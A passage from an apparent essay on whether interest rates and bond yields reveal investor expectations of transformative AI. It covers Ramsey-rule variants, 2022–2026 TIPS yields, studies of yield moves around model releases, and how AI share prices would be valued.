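With λ at 0, nobody has a reason to race, and the model becomes Chow and colleagues' model without the extinction risk. One-year rates are then only about 3%. Households still expect growth of 30% after AI arrives, but AI probably won't arrive within the next year, so that expectation hardly affects one-year rates. Almost all of the increase to 10–16% therefore comes from the race.

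The households in the race would all be better off if they could agree to stop. Each one cuts its consumption to get ahead of the others, but since they all do it, their shares of AI labour stay the same. The extra saving also pays for more machines, so each additional machine earns less. The productive return on capital ends up below the return on bonds, the reverse of the 2026 result.

| | 2025 model | 2026 model |
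|---|---|---|
| Growth once AI has arrived | 30% | 11% |
| What households can buy if they fear for their wages | Capital or bonds | Only safe assets |
| What they do with their savings | Compete for capital | Crowd into bonds |
| Safe rate | 10–16% for one year | Near zero |
| Productive return on capital | Below the safe rate | More than 20 points above it |

People in both models save more because AI threatens their wages. If they can buy the asset that will replace those wages, they want it so much that bonds must pay high interest to compete. If they can't, they will accept almost no interest on bonds, because bonds are the best protection they have. Blockworks reports that Maresca, in the later paper, describes the two models as the ends of the range of theoretical possibilities. Real workers are in between, since most can buy some shares but few could buy enough to replace a salary.

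The race depends on some strong assumptions. Maresca doesn't derive the rule that gives AI labour to the wealthy, which could represent purchases in a market or political influence. Maresca also assumes that the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can get more only if another gets less. In reality, companies can build more data centres, and a household that wants more AI labour could pay for new capacity instead of outbidding other households. Maresca acknowledges this and leaves it to later research.

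The households also believe forecasts from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has studied AI timelines in depth, and from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Maresca suspects that the average household doesn't pay much attention to AI and expects life to go on as before. If so, the race may not have started, and we can learn little from today's interest rates about how strong it would be.

### New things to buy

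The Ramsey rule also assumes that people who get richer buy more of the same goods. In the talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Philip Trammell imagines a society in which the only consumer good is the horse. A second horse is useful, but the thousandth is worth very little, and no number of horses would give their owner the life of a middle-class American today. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the real example of Nathan Rothschild, an enormously rich banker who died of an infection in 1836. An extra pound was worth almost nothing to him, because no one could sell him an antibiotic.

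Suppose, as Trammell does, that people spread their spending evenly over many products, none of which is a good replacement for another. The value of an extra dollar then depends on how much they already consume of each product. If total consumption doubles and the number of products doubles too, people consume as much of each one as they did before, and an extra dollar is as valuable as it ever was. The Ramsey rule becomes

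r = ρ + δ + θ(g − n)

where n is the yearly growth in the range of products. If n is zero, this is the ordinary rule. If the range of products grows as fast as consumption, growth has no effect on the real rate at all.

This might explain why real rates are so low even in normal times. With θ at 5 and growth at 2%, the ordinary rule gave an implausible 11%, but the rate would be only 2% if the range of products grew by 1.8% a year. Trammell points to the related puzzle that people behave as if θ were high when they choose between shares and bonds, giving up a lot of return to avoid risk, but as if it were low when they save for a future in which they expect to be richer anyway. New products would produce this pattern by keeping future dollars valuable, although Trammell doesn't think they are necessarily the main reason for it.

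In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Nicholas Decker (2025) argues against the idea that interest rates can reveal whether AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, is coming. Decker points out that televisions have become both cheaper and much better. If goods improve greatly while their prices stay the same, a dollar will do more for its owner in the future than it does now. People would then want to save more, so falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

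Better quality isn't enough for this, though. Suppose a television that is twice as good is worth the same to its owner as two of the old ones. A dollar then buys twice as much television, but the owner already has twice as much and values any addition less. With θ at 1 these effects cancel out, and with θ at 2 the value of an extra dollar halves. Trammell similarly distinguishes a loaf of bread that is twice as big, which is only more bread, from a product that does something no existing product can do. Decker's argument works only if AI creates many products that do new things and people expect them early enough to save for them.

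Trammell doesn't go as far as Decker. He argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that new products slow the fall in marginal utility without stopping it. He also thinks most investors who saw an AI boom coming would expect an extra dollar to be worth less to them. If he's right, low interest rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon, though weaker evidence than the plain rule suggests.

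In the example above, the range of products grew 90% as fast as consumption. If that proportion held at 30% growth, the formula would give a real rate of 16%, compared with 151% under the plain rule with the same θ. New goods would remove almost all of the increase predicted by the plain rule, but the rate would still be far higher than any in the inflation-linked bond data. To keep the rate at 2%, the range of products would have to grow by 29.8% a year.

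Nobody has a good direct measure of n, but Trammell and Jones have tried to measure something closely related. They start from what people pay to avoid a small risk of death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk implicitly values a life at $10 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. That value can rise because life has become better or because money has become less valuable, and interest rates help separate the two. In the simplest version, the growth rate of lifetime utility equals the growth rate of the value of a statistical life, minus r, plus ρ.

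Lifetime utility in the United States may have grown more than fivefold since 1940 by this method, compared with a rough doubling by conventional calculations based on consumption. That would fit a large role for new goods. But Trammell and Jones report that if the right interest rate were 4 percentage points higher than the Treasury bill rate they use, lifetime utility would have fallen by more than half. The method also takes the low interest rate as an input, so if rates were low for other reasons, such as an ageing population, it would overstate the gain from new goods.

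### Growth that the statistics miss

Growth figures can also fail to reflect a transformation that comes from new goods. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy that produces only food, and 5% more of it each year. Then someone invents the string quartet. The supply of quartets grows by 1% a year, and people are clearly better off, since they have as much food as before and also have music.

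Measured growth still falls. Statisticians calculate it as an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. As food becomes plentiful, people care less about getting more of it and spend a larger share of their money on quartets. When quartets make up half of spending, measured growth is 3%. In the long run, quartets make up nearly all spending, and measured growth approaches 1%.

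The real interest rate would fall too. With θ at 2 and ρ at 1%, it would be 11% in the economy with only food and about 3% once people spent nearly everything on quartets. But anyone who lent money to buy food later would still earn about 11% a year in food, because food would keep getting cheaper relative to quartets. The official real rate would therefore greatly understate the return for a donor who wants to feed people, though not for one who wants to fund string quartets.

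Anyone can have as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Trammell builds a model in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as old books have. Measured growth never accelerates in this model, because by the time each good becomes free, people have moved their spending to goods that are still scarce. Growth stays constant at 400% a year, a number that comes from how Trammell set up the model and isn't a forecast.

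AI could push in the same direction if it helped researchers invent more kinds of goods. Each kind would then get a smaller share of the research and might improve more slowly. Trammell still thinks full automation would quite likely make measured growth explode, since robots that can build robots could multiply extremely fast. His median guess is that growth will peak at about ten times its current rate, close to the 30% threshold for explosive growth. He sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or services that people want from other humans, permanently keeps growth below that level.

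### Keeping up with the neighbours

The Ramsey rule also assumes people care only about their own consumption. Trammell mentions a 1994 model by the economist Jordi Galí in which they care both about their own consumption and about how it compares with everyone else's. If Ann alone became three times richer tomorrow, she might have little use for another dollar, but if everyone around her became three times richer over the next 40 years, she would still want that dollar so she could keep up.

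One way to write this is to let s be the extent to which other people's growth offsets Ann's own. The rule is then

r = ρ + δ + θ(1 − s)g

If s is 0, Ann ignores her neighbours and the ordinary rule applies. If s is 1, the value of an extra dollar depends only on how she compares with them. Growth that everyone shares doesn't change that, so the real rate stays at ρ + δ whether the economy grows by 2% or by 30%. If s is one half, ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and we again ignore extinction, growth of 30% gives a real rate of 16%, compared with 31% under the ordinary rule.

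The extreme case requires an odd assumption, that a dollar buys as much standing in a rich society as in a poor one. Suppose a $1,000 watch impresses people who earn $50,000. Once they earn $65,000, it may take a $1,300 watch to impress them as much. If so, a dollar buys less standing as incomes rise, and the real rate still rises by one point for each point of growth, even if people care only about standing.

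Growth from AI might also be shared unequally. People who expect to fall behind others will value a future dollar more, and will save for the same reason as the workers in Maresca's 2026 model.

People also get used to what they have. Trammell notes that someone whose wealth suddenly tripled would hardly know what to do with the money, but that most people develop expensive tastes over decades. This could keep rates low when growth is slow and steady. It should matter less in an explosion, because at 30% growth incomes triple in a little over four years, which may be too little time for tastes to adjust.

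### What an investor would earn

New products and rivalry with the neighbours could keep interest rates low by making people more willing to save. By themselves, they don't make safe bonds pay less than other investments. If people save more, companies can raise money cheaply and buy more machines, until another machine earns little more than a bond. The donor would then get a low return on any investment.

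But if machines replace workers completely, technology sets the return, and the extra saving raises growth. With a 31% return on machines, ρ at 1% and θ at 1, consumption grows by 30% a year if the range of products is fixed and by 40% if the range grows by 10% a year. The return is 31% in both cases. Decker's prediction of high saving could therefore come true without the fall in interest rates.

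Safe bonds can pay nothing while capital pays 20% only if something keeps savers from moving their money from bonds into capital. In Maresca's 2026 model, capital owners want compensation for risk and workers can't buy capital. A smaller gap may already exist. Marx and colleagues (2021) studied why interest rates had fallen in recent decades while the return on capital had not. According to the literature review in *Rethinking Indonesia's Public Debt in the Era of Negative Interest Rate-Growth Differentials* (2025), they concluded that investors had come to demand more compensation for risk, partly because investors had become more cautious and partly because bonds had become better protection against a fall in share prices.

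So a low bond yield doesn't refute the case for waiting, but it doesn't support it either, since yields would also be low if investors expected no boom. If Maresca's 2026 model is right, a foundation could do much better than the workers in the model because it is free to buy shares, but it would have to take the same risk as Ben.

In the example with Ann and Ben, someone who buys a share of the machines' income gains 56% in a good year and loses 24% in a bad one. Suppose a foundation put $1 billion into this investment for ten years, and each year was equally likely to be good or bad. It would end up with $4.3 billion on average. With five good years and five bad ones, it would have about $2.3 billion. There is roughly a one-in-six chance that it would have less than it started with. In safe bonds at 0%, it would still have $1 billion.

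## What do bond prices say about transformative AI?

Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). A foundation that put $1 billion into them and held them to maturity would end up with about $1.33 billion in today's money, far less than the tenfold gain MacAskill and Davidson have in mind. But ten-year real yields have not been this high since the 2008 financial crisis, and some investors think AI is part of the reason.

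### Real yields since 2022

Longer bonds pay slightly more. The 20-year yield averaged 2.92% in September 2026, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity*. In August, the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at a yield of 2.973%, the highest at any auction of these bonds since it brought them back in 2010, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The ten-year yield has since risen by about half a percentage point, so the 30-year yield has probably passed 3%.

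The ten-year figures below come from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* and the 30-year figures from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, both in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They are monthly averages, except for the last 30-year figure, which is the auction yield.

| | Ten-year TIPS | 30-year TIPS |
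|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | −0.69% | −0.14% |
| October 2022 | 1.59% | 1.71% |
| January 2023 | 1.29% | 1.42% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.62% | 1.93% |
| December 2024 | 2.09% | 2.31% |
| August 2026 | 2.40% | 2.97% |

Almost two thirds of the rise in the ten-year yield since January 2022 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. The obvious explanation for that part is that the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to fight inflation. The yield has risen by about 1.3 percentage points since ChatGPT's release. Based on the average coefficient in Chow and colleagues' bond data, investors would have had to raise their forecasts of yearly growth by about 2.5 points to produce that rise.

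Yields can also get this high without optimism about growth. The ten-year yield averaged 2.89% in November 2008, when the economy was shrinking fast and investors were selling many kinds of bonds to raise cash.

Comparing yields at different maturities gives a rough idea of the real rates investors expect in later decades. The 10-year and 20-year yields for September imply a real rate of about 3.2% for the second decade, and the 20-year and 30-year yields for August imply about 3.4% for the third. Under the plain Ramsey rule, the rate would be 31% in an economy growing at 30% a year, so these prices are hard to reconcile with a widespread and confident belief in explosive growth at any time before 2056.

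### Either AI is far off or the market is wrong

In January 2023, when 30-year TIPS yielded only 1.4%, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real rates should be much higher if investors expected transformative AI within about 30 years, whether they thought it would make them rich or kill them. So either transformative AI is further off than that, or the market is wrong.

People who believe the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect available information and so no one can expect to beat the market by using it, will prefer the first answer. People who prefer the second should be able to profit by betting against long-term bonds. They would borrow a bond, sell it, and buy it back more cheaply once yields have risen. The bet pays as soon as enough other investors change their minds, which could happen before transformative AI arrives.

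This bet would have done well. An inflation-linked bond that pays nothing until 2053 would have lost roughly 30% of its real value between January 2023 and August 2026. But anyone who made the bet would have had to endure large losses along the way, since the same bond gained about a fifth between October 2023 and September 2024. The profit doesn't show that they were right about AI, because they would have earned the same amount if yields had risen only because governments were borrowing more.

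A donor who trusts the market has to doubt that growth will accelerate sharply within the next decade or two, which is the first of the five premises behind the case for waiting. If the donor doesn't trust the market, they can keep that premise, and may find that AI shares are cheap too, but they have to explain why investors with billions at stake have missed the opportunity.

Bond investors may not have thought about transformative AI six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, but that explanation is much less plausible now that borrowing by AI companies is one of the main topics in the bond market.

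Another explanation is that too few people can correct the price. Pension funds and insurers hold long-term bonds to match promised payments, so they don't sell just because a researcher expects an intelligence explosion. A hedge fund could bet against the bonds, but it might lose its clients years before it was proved right. Ordinary people can't do much either. If Ann expected to be rich in ten years, she might want to borrow $1 million and spend it now, but no bank would lend it to her at the rate the government pays.

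Expectations of transformative AI can raise bond yields even if investors with those expectations prefer to buy AI shares, which could multiply in value. If many of them sell bonds to pay for the shares, yields rise.

Someone who finds Maresca's 2026 model or Trammell's work on new products convincing can trust the bond market and also expect transformative AI soon. In both, investors can expect a boom and still accept low interest rates.

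### How likely a boom do today's yields allow?

Even if the Ramsey rule is right, a yield of 3% is consistent with different probabilities of a boom, because we can't observe what the yield would be if nobody expected one.

Suppose again that a boom means growth of 30% and a real rate of 31%. The table shows how likely a boom would have to be to explain today's yields, under different assumptions about the real rate without a boom. The two columns are separate calculations.

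| Real rate without a boom | Chance of a boom starting in five years, from a ten-year yield of 2.9% | Chance of a boom starting in 20 years, from a 30-year yield of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 47% |
| 2% | 11% | 27% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% |

All three rows are defensible. Ten-year TIPS yielded about 2% from 2003 to 2007 but less than 1% for most of the 2010s, and governments have much more debt now than in either period. So bond prices are consistent with an almost 50% chance of a boom in the 2040s, or with no chance at all.

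The shorter horizon is more informative and matters more to a donor who plans to wait about ten years. If investors gave even odds to a boom starting in five years, the ten-year yield would be about 6.8%, assuming an ordinary rate of 2%. The actual yield is less than half that. A donor who thinks such a boom is more likely than not therefore gives it higher odds than bond investors do, unless something other than their growth forecast is holding yields down.

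This reading fits Halperin's view in 2026 that interest rates would reveal an expectation of 10% growth but would hardly reveal one of 5%. A 3% yield is then evidence that explosive growth is not widely expected, but almost no evidence about whether investors expect a milder boom.

### What happens when a new model comes out

We don't know what interest rates would be if investors didn't expect transformative AI, but this is less of a problem when studying changes over a few weeks, because ageing and government debt barely change in that time. If investors learn something about the future of AI when a company releases a new model, bond yields should move around that date.

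Andrews and Farboodi tested this using 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Sixteen were in 2025, often only days apart, so the weeks after one release overlapped with the weeks before the next. They therefore used a regression that splits each day's change in yields among all the releases near it. They then added up the estimated daily changes over two windows, covering 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release.

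Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. The simple theory predicts that yields should instead rise on news that transformative AI is getting closer.

A fall of 0.1 points is not unusual in a bond market, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often it would happen by chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation for each set. In a second test, they kept the real dates but shifted the yield history forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. They also corrected for testing many bonds, since one might show a large fall by chance.

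They then split the releases using Metaculus, the forecasting platform, where people predict when a general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. These are the corrected p-values, the chance of getting a result at least this extreme if the releases had no effect:

| | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
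|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 releases with an earlier forecast | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 releases with a later forecast | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The result for all releases is only suggestive. It is significant at the 5% level in just one of the four tests, and doubling the smaller p-value to get a single one for both windows gives 0.078. The result for the 17 releases is much stronger, and the size of the changes gives it some support. For TIPS of ten to 20 years, the correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in yields was about 0.6 over the shorter window, so yields tended to fall most when forecasters brought their dates forward most. Over the longer window, the correlation was not statistically significant.

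Andrews and Farboodi find that their result holds when they remove any single release date, including that of GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. It also holds, at least for long-term bonds, when they control for economic news, stock market volatility and the tone of newspaper articles. Removing certain sets of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant, though yields still fall.

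Two features of the result still make other explanations, such as unrelated news from the same weeks, hard to dismiss. First, yields start to fall two or three weeks before the release. Some outsiders see models early (the evaluator METR had GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did), but a week of access for a few testers doesn't obviously explain a fall that starts earlier than that. Second, neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that many AI companies use, moved much more than they did around random dates. Share prices are volatile, so a real effect could be hard to see, but it would be odd for a new model to change the price of Treasury bonds and not the price of Nvidia's shares.

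### What investors would have to believe

If the fall in yields is real, then in Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, with θ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or complete abundance) by 0.098 percentage points. The second number is twice the first because the Ramsey rule multiplies growth by θ. Greater uncertainty could also lower yields in this model, but it seems to have played very little part.

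These numbers are small for one release, but over all 30 they add up to either a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in expected yearly growth, which would wipe out most of the growth that rich countries are used to, or a fall of 2.9 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. For the chance to fall that far, investors must have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, which amounts to almost 60% over 30 years. A risk of that size should have added 2.9 points to the yield on its own, yet 30-year TIPS yielded only 1.6% in November 2022.

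The difference between the price changes of ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS is also evidence that investors changed more than their estimate of the chance of extinction or abundance. An ordinary Treasury bond and a TIPS that pay out on the same day in 2040 would both be worthless to their owners if humanity had died out by then, or if nobody needed money any more. If investors had only changed their minds about the chance of such an outcome, both prices would have moved by the same proportion. But the price of ordinary long-term bonds rose more than that of TIPS, which suggests that investors also came to expect less inflation.

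TIPS yields also fell most at short maturities around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward. I would expect the reverse if investors were mainly thinking about a transformed economy in the 2040s. Falling short-term yields seem more likely to reflect a worry that growth will slow soon, or a hope that the Federal Reserve will cut rates. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but the prospect of AI that only replaces some office workers might move yields in the same direction.

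### Open and closed models

Almost all the models in that study are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. Other companies, such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can download and run the models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added many of these open models to the sample and got very different results.

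Over the shorter window, long-term Treasury yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the releases of 24 closed models, much as before, but rose by about the same amount around the releases of 23 open models. Across all 47 models, the effect was roughly zero.

The rises and falls roughly cancel, so the total is no longer implausibly large. But the opposite movements are hard to explain as investors updating their views about the arrival of transformative AI. Open and closed models use very similar technology, so both kinds of release should then have moved yields in the same direction. Björkegren checked whether open models had a different effect because they were weaker, further behind the best models, or more often Chinese, and found nothing important.

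He suggests that investors may care who receives the gains. A closed model could bring large profits to one company, while an open model lets thousands of firms use AI cheaply, and some of them may borrow to buy their own computers. This explanation is reasonable, but it requires bond investors to distinguish finely between dozens of software releases. The rise in yields around open models is also less certain than the fall around closed ones, since in some of his tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

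The two studies also disagree about the forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi found that it matters a great deal whether a release moved the Metaculus date forwards or backwards, while Björkegren found no meaningful difference between the two groups. Andrews and Farboodi's later sample, which runs to December 2025 and uses a different list of models, may explain the disagreement. But if a result depends on which models are on the list, a few dozen release dates are probably too few to settle the question.

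### How good news about AI could lower yields

Economists have proposed several ways yields could fall even if investors expect AI to raise growth. One is Maresca's model, in which workers can only buy safe assets. Andrews and Farboodi discuss two others.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue that if AI makes the economy grow faster, tax revenue will rise and the national debt will become easier to repay. Treasury bonds will then be safer, so investors will accept a lower yield. The fall in long-term inflation expectations fits this account, since a government that can't pay its debts may let inflation reduce their real value.

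Other prices fit this explanation less well. The cost of insuring against a US default in the next five years barely changed around the releases. If the good news were only about government bonds, the extra yield on corporate bonds should have grown, because companies would not have become safer. Around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward, it shrank by a small amount that could easily be chance. Neither test is decisive, because a fiscal crisis might be more than five years away and good news about AI could also make companies safer.

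Caballero (2026) applies the argument about saving by the rich to the owners of AI, who would put part of their gains into bonds. This would lower government and corporate bond yields together, which is what happened. This explanation would also fit Björkegren's result if closed models make the rich richer and open models spread the gains. But it doesn't obviously explain why Nvidia's shares didn't move.

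None of these accounts explains why yields fell around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward but did not rise around the other 13. Andrews and Farboodi think those 13 may not have been bad news about AI progress. On other Metaculus questions, such as whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, even those releases made forecasters a little more optimistic.

Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer growth expectations from corporate spending rather than bond prices. They argue that large technology firms would not invest so much in AI unless someone expected it to be profitable. Using a model based on this spending and the industry's own forecasts, they estimate that expected growth for the whole economy is high. This can be reconciled with bond prices because they also find large uncertainty about growth, which lowers the real rate. With θ at 2, an extra three percentage points of expected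 growth would raise the rate by six points. If growth could also easily turn out 17 points higher or lower than expected, precautionary saving would offset that increase.

However, spending by a few companies isn't a very good guide to what investors in general believe. A company may build data centres to avoid losing its market to a rival, even if it thinks the industry as a whole is spending too much. Its managers also stand to gain far more from a boom than the pension funds that lend to the company.

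### Why yields rose in 2026

The studies of model releases end in 2025, and real yields have risen a good deal since then. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, compared ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds with TIPS and found that most of the increase in the ordinary bonds' yield since late February came from real yields rather than expected inflation. Axios' *The great rate reset* (2026) reports that the average inflation over ten years implied by bond prices was 2.28% in July, below its level in early May.

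Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and other companies that build AI had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). Investors will buy only a limited number of bonds at a given price, so each new issue pushes yields up a little.

Borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates, but this rise is little evidence of what lenders expect from AI. Suppose Ann lends Ben $1 billion to build a data centre, although she thinks AI will change nothing. Ben's demand for money still raises the interest rate. If the data centre fails to earn a profit, Ben and his shareholders lose first, and Ann may still get her money back. Higher yields for this reason show that some companies are confident about AI, which we already knew from their spending.

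It also goes against Caballero's account, at least for now. AI can create a glut of savings only if its owners earn more than they invest. In 2026 the largest AI investors are borrowing, so they compete with the government for savings instead of adding to them.

Governments are borrowing far more than the AI companies. Robertson puts this year's US deficit at $1.9 trillion, almost nine times what those companies had raised by August. One fund manager he quotes thinks defence and energy matter more than AI for European yields. Central banks have also stopped the bond purchases that used to hold yields down. Populations age too slowly to explain a rise within a few months, and ageing probably lowers yields anyway.

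The war between the United States and Iran may also have raised real yields. Econbrowser's *real yields surging* (2026) reports that the ten-year TIPS yield rose by 0.69 percentage points from the start of the war until July, and the 30-year yield by 0.55. A war can raise real yields if it makes investors expect higher interest rates from the central bank or more government borrowing. But the war overlapped with the wave of AI bonds, so the timing can't separate their effects.

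Comparing maturities gives a little evidence about why yields rose. If the 30-year yield rises by 0.55 percentage points and the ten-year yield by 0.69, the implied rate for the last 20 years has risen by only about 0.48. Expectations of a lasting boom beginning in the 2030s should raise the distant rates most. The rise therefore looks more like a result of current conditions, such as heavy borrowing and a stricter Federal Reserve, than of a new belief in explosive growth.

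A long-term yield is the average short-term rate that investors expect over the life of the bond plus a term premium, the extra yield they want for tying up their money. If yields rose in 2026 only because investors were struggling to absorb a large supply of bonds, most of the rise should be in the term premium. *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that three models compared by the housing economist Tom Lawler instead attribute much of the rise in ordinary ten-year yields to higher expected short-term rates. The models give different estimates of how much the term premium contributed.

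Higher expected short-term rates could mean that investors have become more optimistic about growth. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reports that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks an expected AI productivity boom may be part of the reason. Klein (2026), in *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, similarly argues that traders are becoming confident that the decades of weak growth are over. He notes that yields of around 5% are still low compared with growth in US incomes and spending, which is about 7% a year before inflation. But he is describing a return to healthy growth rather than growth of 30%.

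News about AI can still push yields down. On 15 October, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10%, even though two inflation reports came in higher than expected. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes the fall to fears about AI's effect on growth. One day proves very little, but it illustrates the difficulty of interpreting yields, since market commentators used AI to explain both a rise and a fall in the same year.

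### Does AI raise the neutral rate?

Central banks discuss the same problem in terms of the neutral rate, often written r\*, which is the real short-term interest rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows down. The Federal Reserve can hold its rate above or below neutral for a while, but inflation rises if the rate stays too low for long, and unemployment rises if it stays too high. A ten-year yield depends heavily on where investors expect the neutral rate to be once current economic shocks have passed.

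Economists can't observe the neutral rate, so they estimate it from growth, inflation and bond yields. Michael Barr argues that AI could raise it by reducing saving and increasing investment. AI could also lower it if frightened workers save more.

Kevin Warsh's argument for lower interest rates is mostly about inflation, and it conflicts with Barr's less than it seems to. Suppose the neutral real rate is 1% and inflation is 3%. The Federal Reserve then has to set its rate at about 4% to keep the economy steady. If AI raises the neutral rate to 2% and lowers inflation to 2%, the right setting is still about 4%. Warsh would be right about inflation, Barr would be right about the neutral rate, and a lender's real return would have doubled without any change in the Federal Reserve's rate.

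The two views lead to different interest-rate decisions early in the boom. Data centres need workers, electricity and building materials before they add to output. If companies and households spend before that extra output arrives, AI can raise inflation at first, and a central bank that cuts rates because it expects cheaper goods would make inflation worse. If the output arrives quickly, as Warsh expects, the cuts would do no harm.

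Christensen and Rudebusch, at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, could not explain most of the neutral rate's rise of one percentage point since 2020, so their work gives little support to either side. An extra percentage point of interest earns about $120 million on $1 billion lent safely for ten years.

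## Would AI shares earn more than the rest of the market?

At a real yield of about 3%, $1 billion in safe bonds grows to only $1.3 billion in ten years. A donor who hopes to multiply the money has to own shares, and people who argue for waiting usually recommend AI shares. Someone who buys them at today's prices can expect to beat the rest of the market only by bearing a risk that other investors want to avoid or by knowing something that the price doesn't yet reflect.

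### A high profit is not a high return

Suppose a share costs $1 today. It will pay $10 if transformative AI arrives and $0.50 if it doesn't. If we ignore discounting and risk, investors will pay the average of the two payoffs, weighted by how likely they think each one is. With p as the chance they give to transformative AI,

10p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 1

so p is about 5%. A buyer who agrees with the market expects to get $1 back. A buyer who is right to believe that the chance is 50% expects $5.25. The company would be equally profitable for both of them, so the difference comes entirely from what the second buyer knows and the market doesn't.

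That advantage shrinks as other investors change their minds and the price rises:

| Price of the share | Chance of transformative AI that the price implies | Payoff per dollar if AI arrives | Average payoff per dollar if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5% | $10.00 | $5.25 |
| $2 | 16% | $5.00 | $2.63 |
| $3 | 26% | $3.33 | $1.75 |
| $5.25 | 50% | $1.90 | $1.00 |
| $8 | 79% | $1.25 | $0.66 |

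At $8, the buyer still makes money if AI arrives, but loses money on average. Even at $1, a buyer who is right about the odds has a 50% chance of losing half the money.

If investors can get rid of a share's risk by spreading their money over many companies, they have no reason to pay less for the share, so the risk doesn't earn them a higher return. They want extra return from shares that pay off mainly when they are already rich, and they accept less from shares that pay off when they are poor.

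Suppose Ann agrees with the market that transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving, but expects to be twice as rich if it does. With θ at 1, a dollar would be worth half as much to her in that case, so she would pay at most $0.74 for the share. At that price, she would earn 36% on average. If she instead expects AI to halve her income, a dollar would be worth twice as much to her, and she would pay up to $1.53. At that price, she would lose about a third of her money on average, and might accept that for the same reason people buy fire insurance.

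### Why faster growth can lower share prices

Faster growth raises profits, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. Take a company that earns $100 this year and whose profit keeps pace with the economy. The table shows what its profit in ten years' time is worth today, with ρ at 1% and a discount rate from the plain Ramsey rule:

| Growth per year | Profit in ten years | Value today, θ = 0.5 | Value today, θ = 1 | Value today, θ = 2 |
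|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $122 | $100 | $90 | $74 |
| 30% | $1,379 | $336 | $90 | $7 |

The two effects cancel out when θ is 1, and the discount effect is larger when θ is above 1. At 30% growth, people are almost 14 times richer after ten years. With θ at 2, they then value an extra dollar about 1/190 as much, so a 14-fold rise in profit falls far short of making up the difference.

Chow and colleagues explain the same ambiguity, but one sentence in their 2023 draft reverses the condition by linking falling share prices to an elasticity of intertemporal substitution above 1 (θ below 1). The example that follows correctly says that with the θ of 10 estimated from mortgage borrowers, news of faster growth would make share prices fall strongly. They add that economists who study the whole economy often set θ above 1, while those who study asset prices typically set it below 1. So the two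 groups would disagree about whether a boom would raise the average share price.

A fall in price hurts existing owners and helps later buyers. With θ at 2, the claim on that future profit drops from $74 to $7 on the day investors learn that the boom is coming. Someone who buys it after the drop earns 71% a year. Someone who bought it for $74 the day before still collects $1,379 in the end, almost 19 times what they paid. If they had instead lent the $74 for one year at a time, they would have ended up with about 11 times that $1,379.

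The profits of a successful AI company could grow much faster than the economy. But if most of those profits are far in the future, a higher discount rate lowers its share price more than most companies'. When the rate rises from 5% to 10%, a profit five years away loses 21% of its value, and one 20 years away loses 61%. The prospect of extinction lowers share prices too.

### Shares as insurance against AI

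*Hedging the Singularity* works out what happens to share prices if the people who buy AI shares fear for their own incomes, as Ann did when she paid $1.53. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, directed the work and supplied an outline and a set of tests. AI agents wrote the paper and revised it repeatedly. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen warns that one proposition is wrong as written. It is about whether households would block AI development, so the results on share prices don't depend on it.

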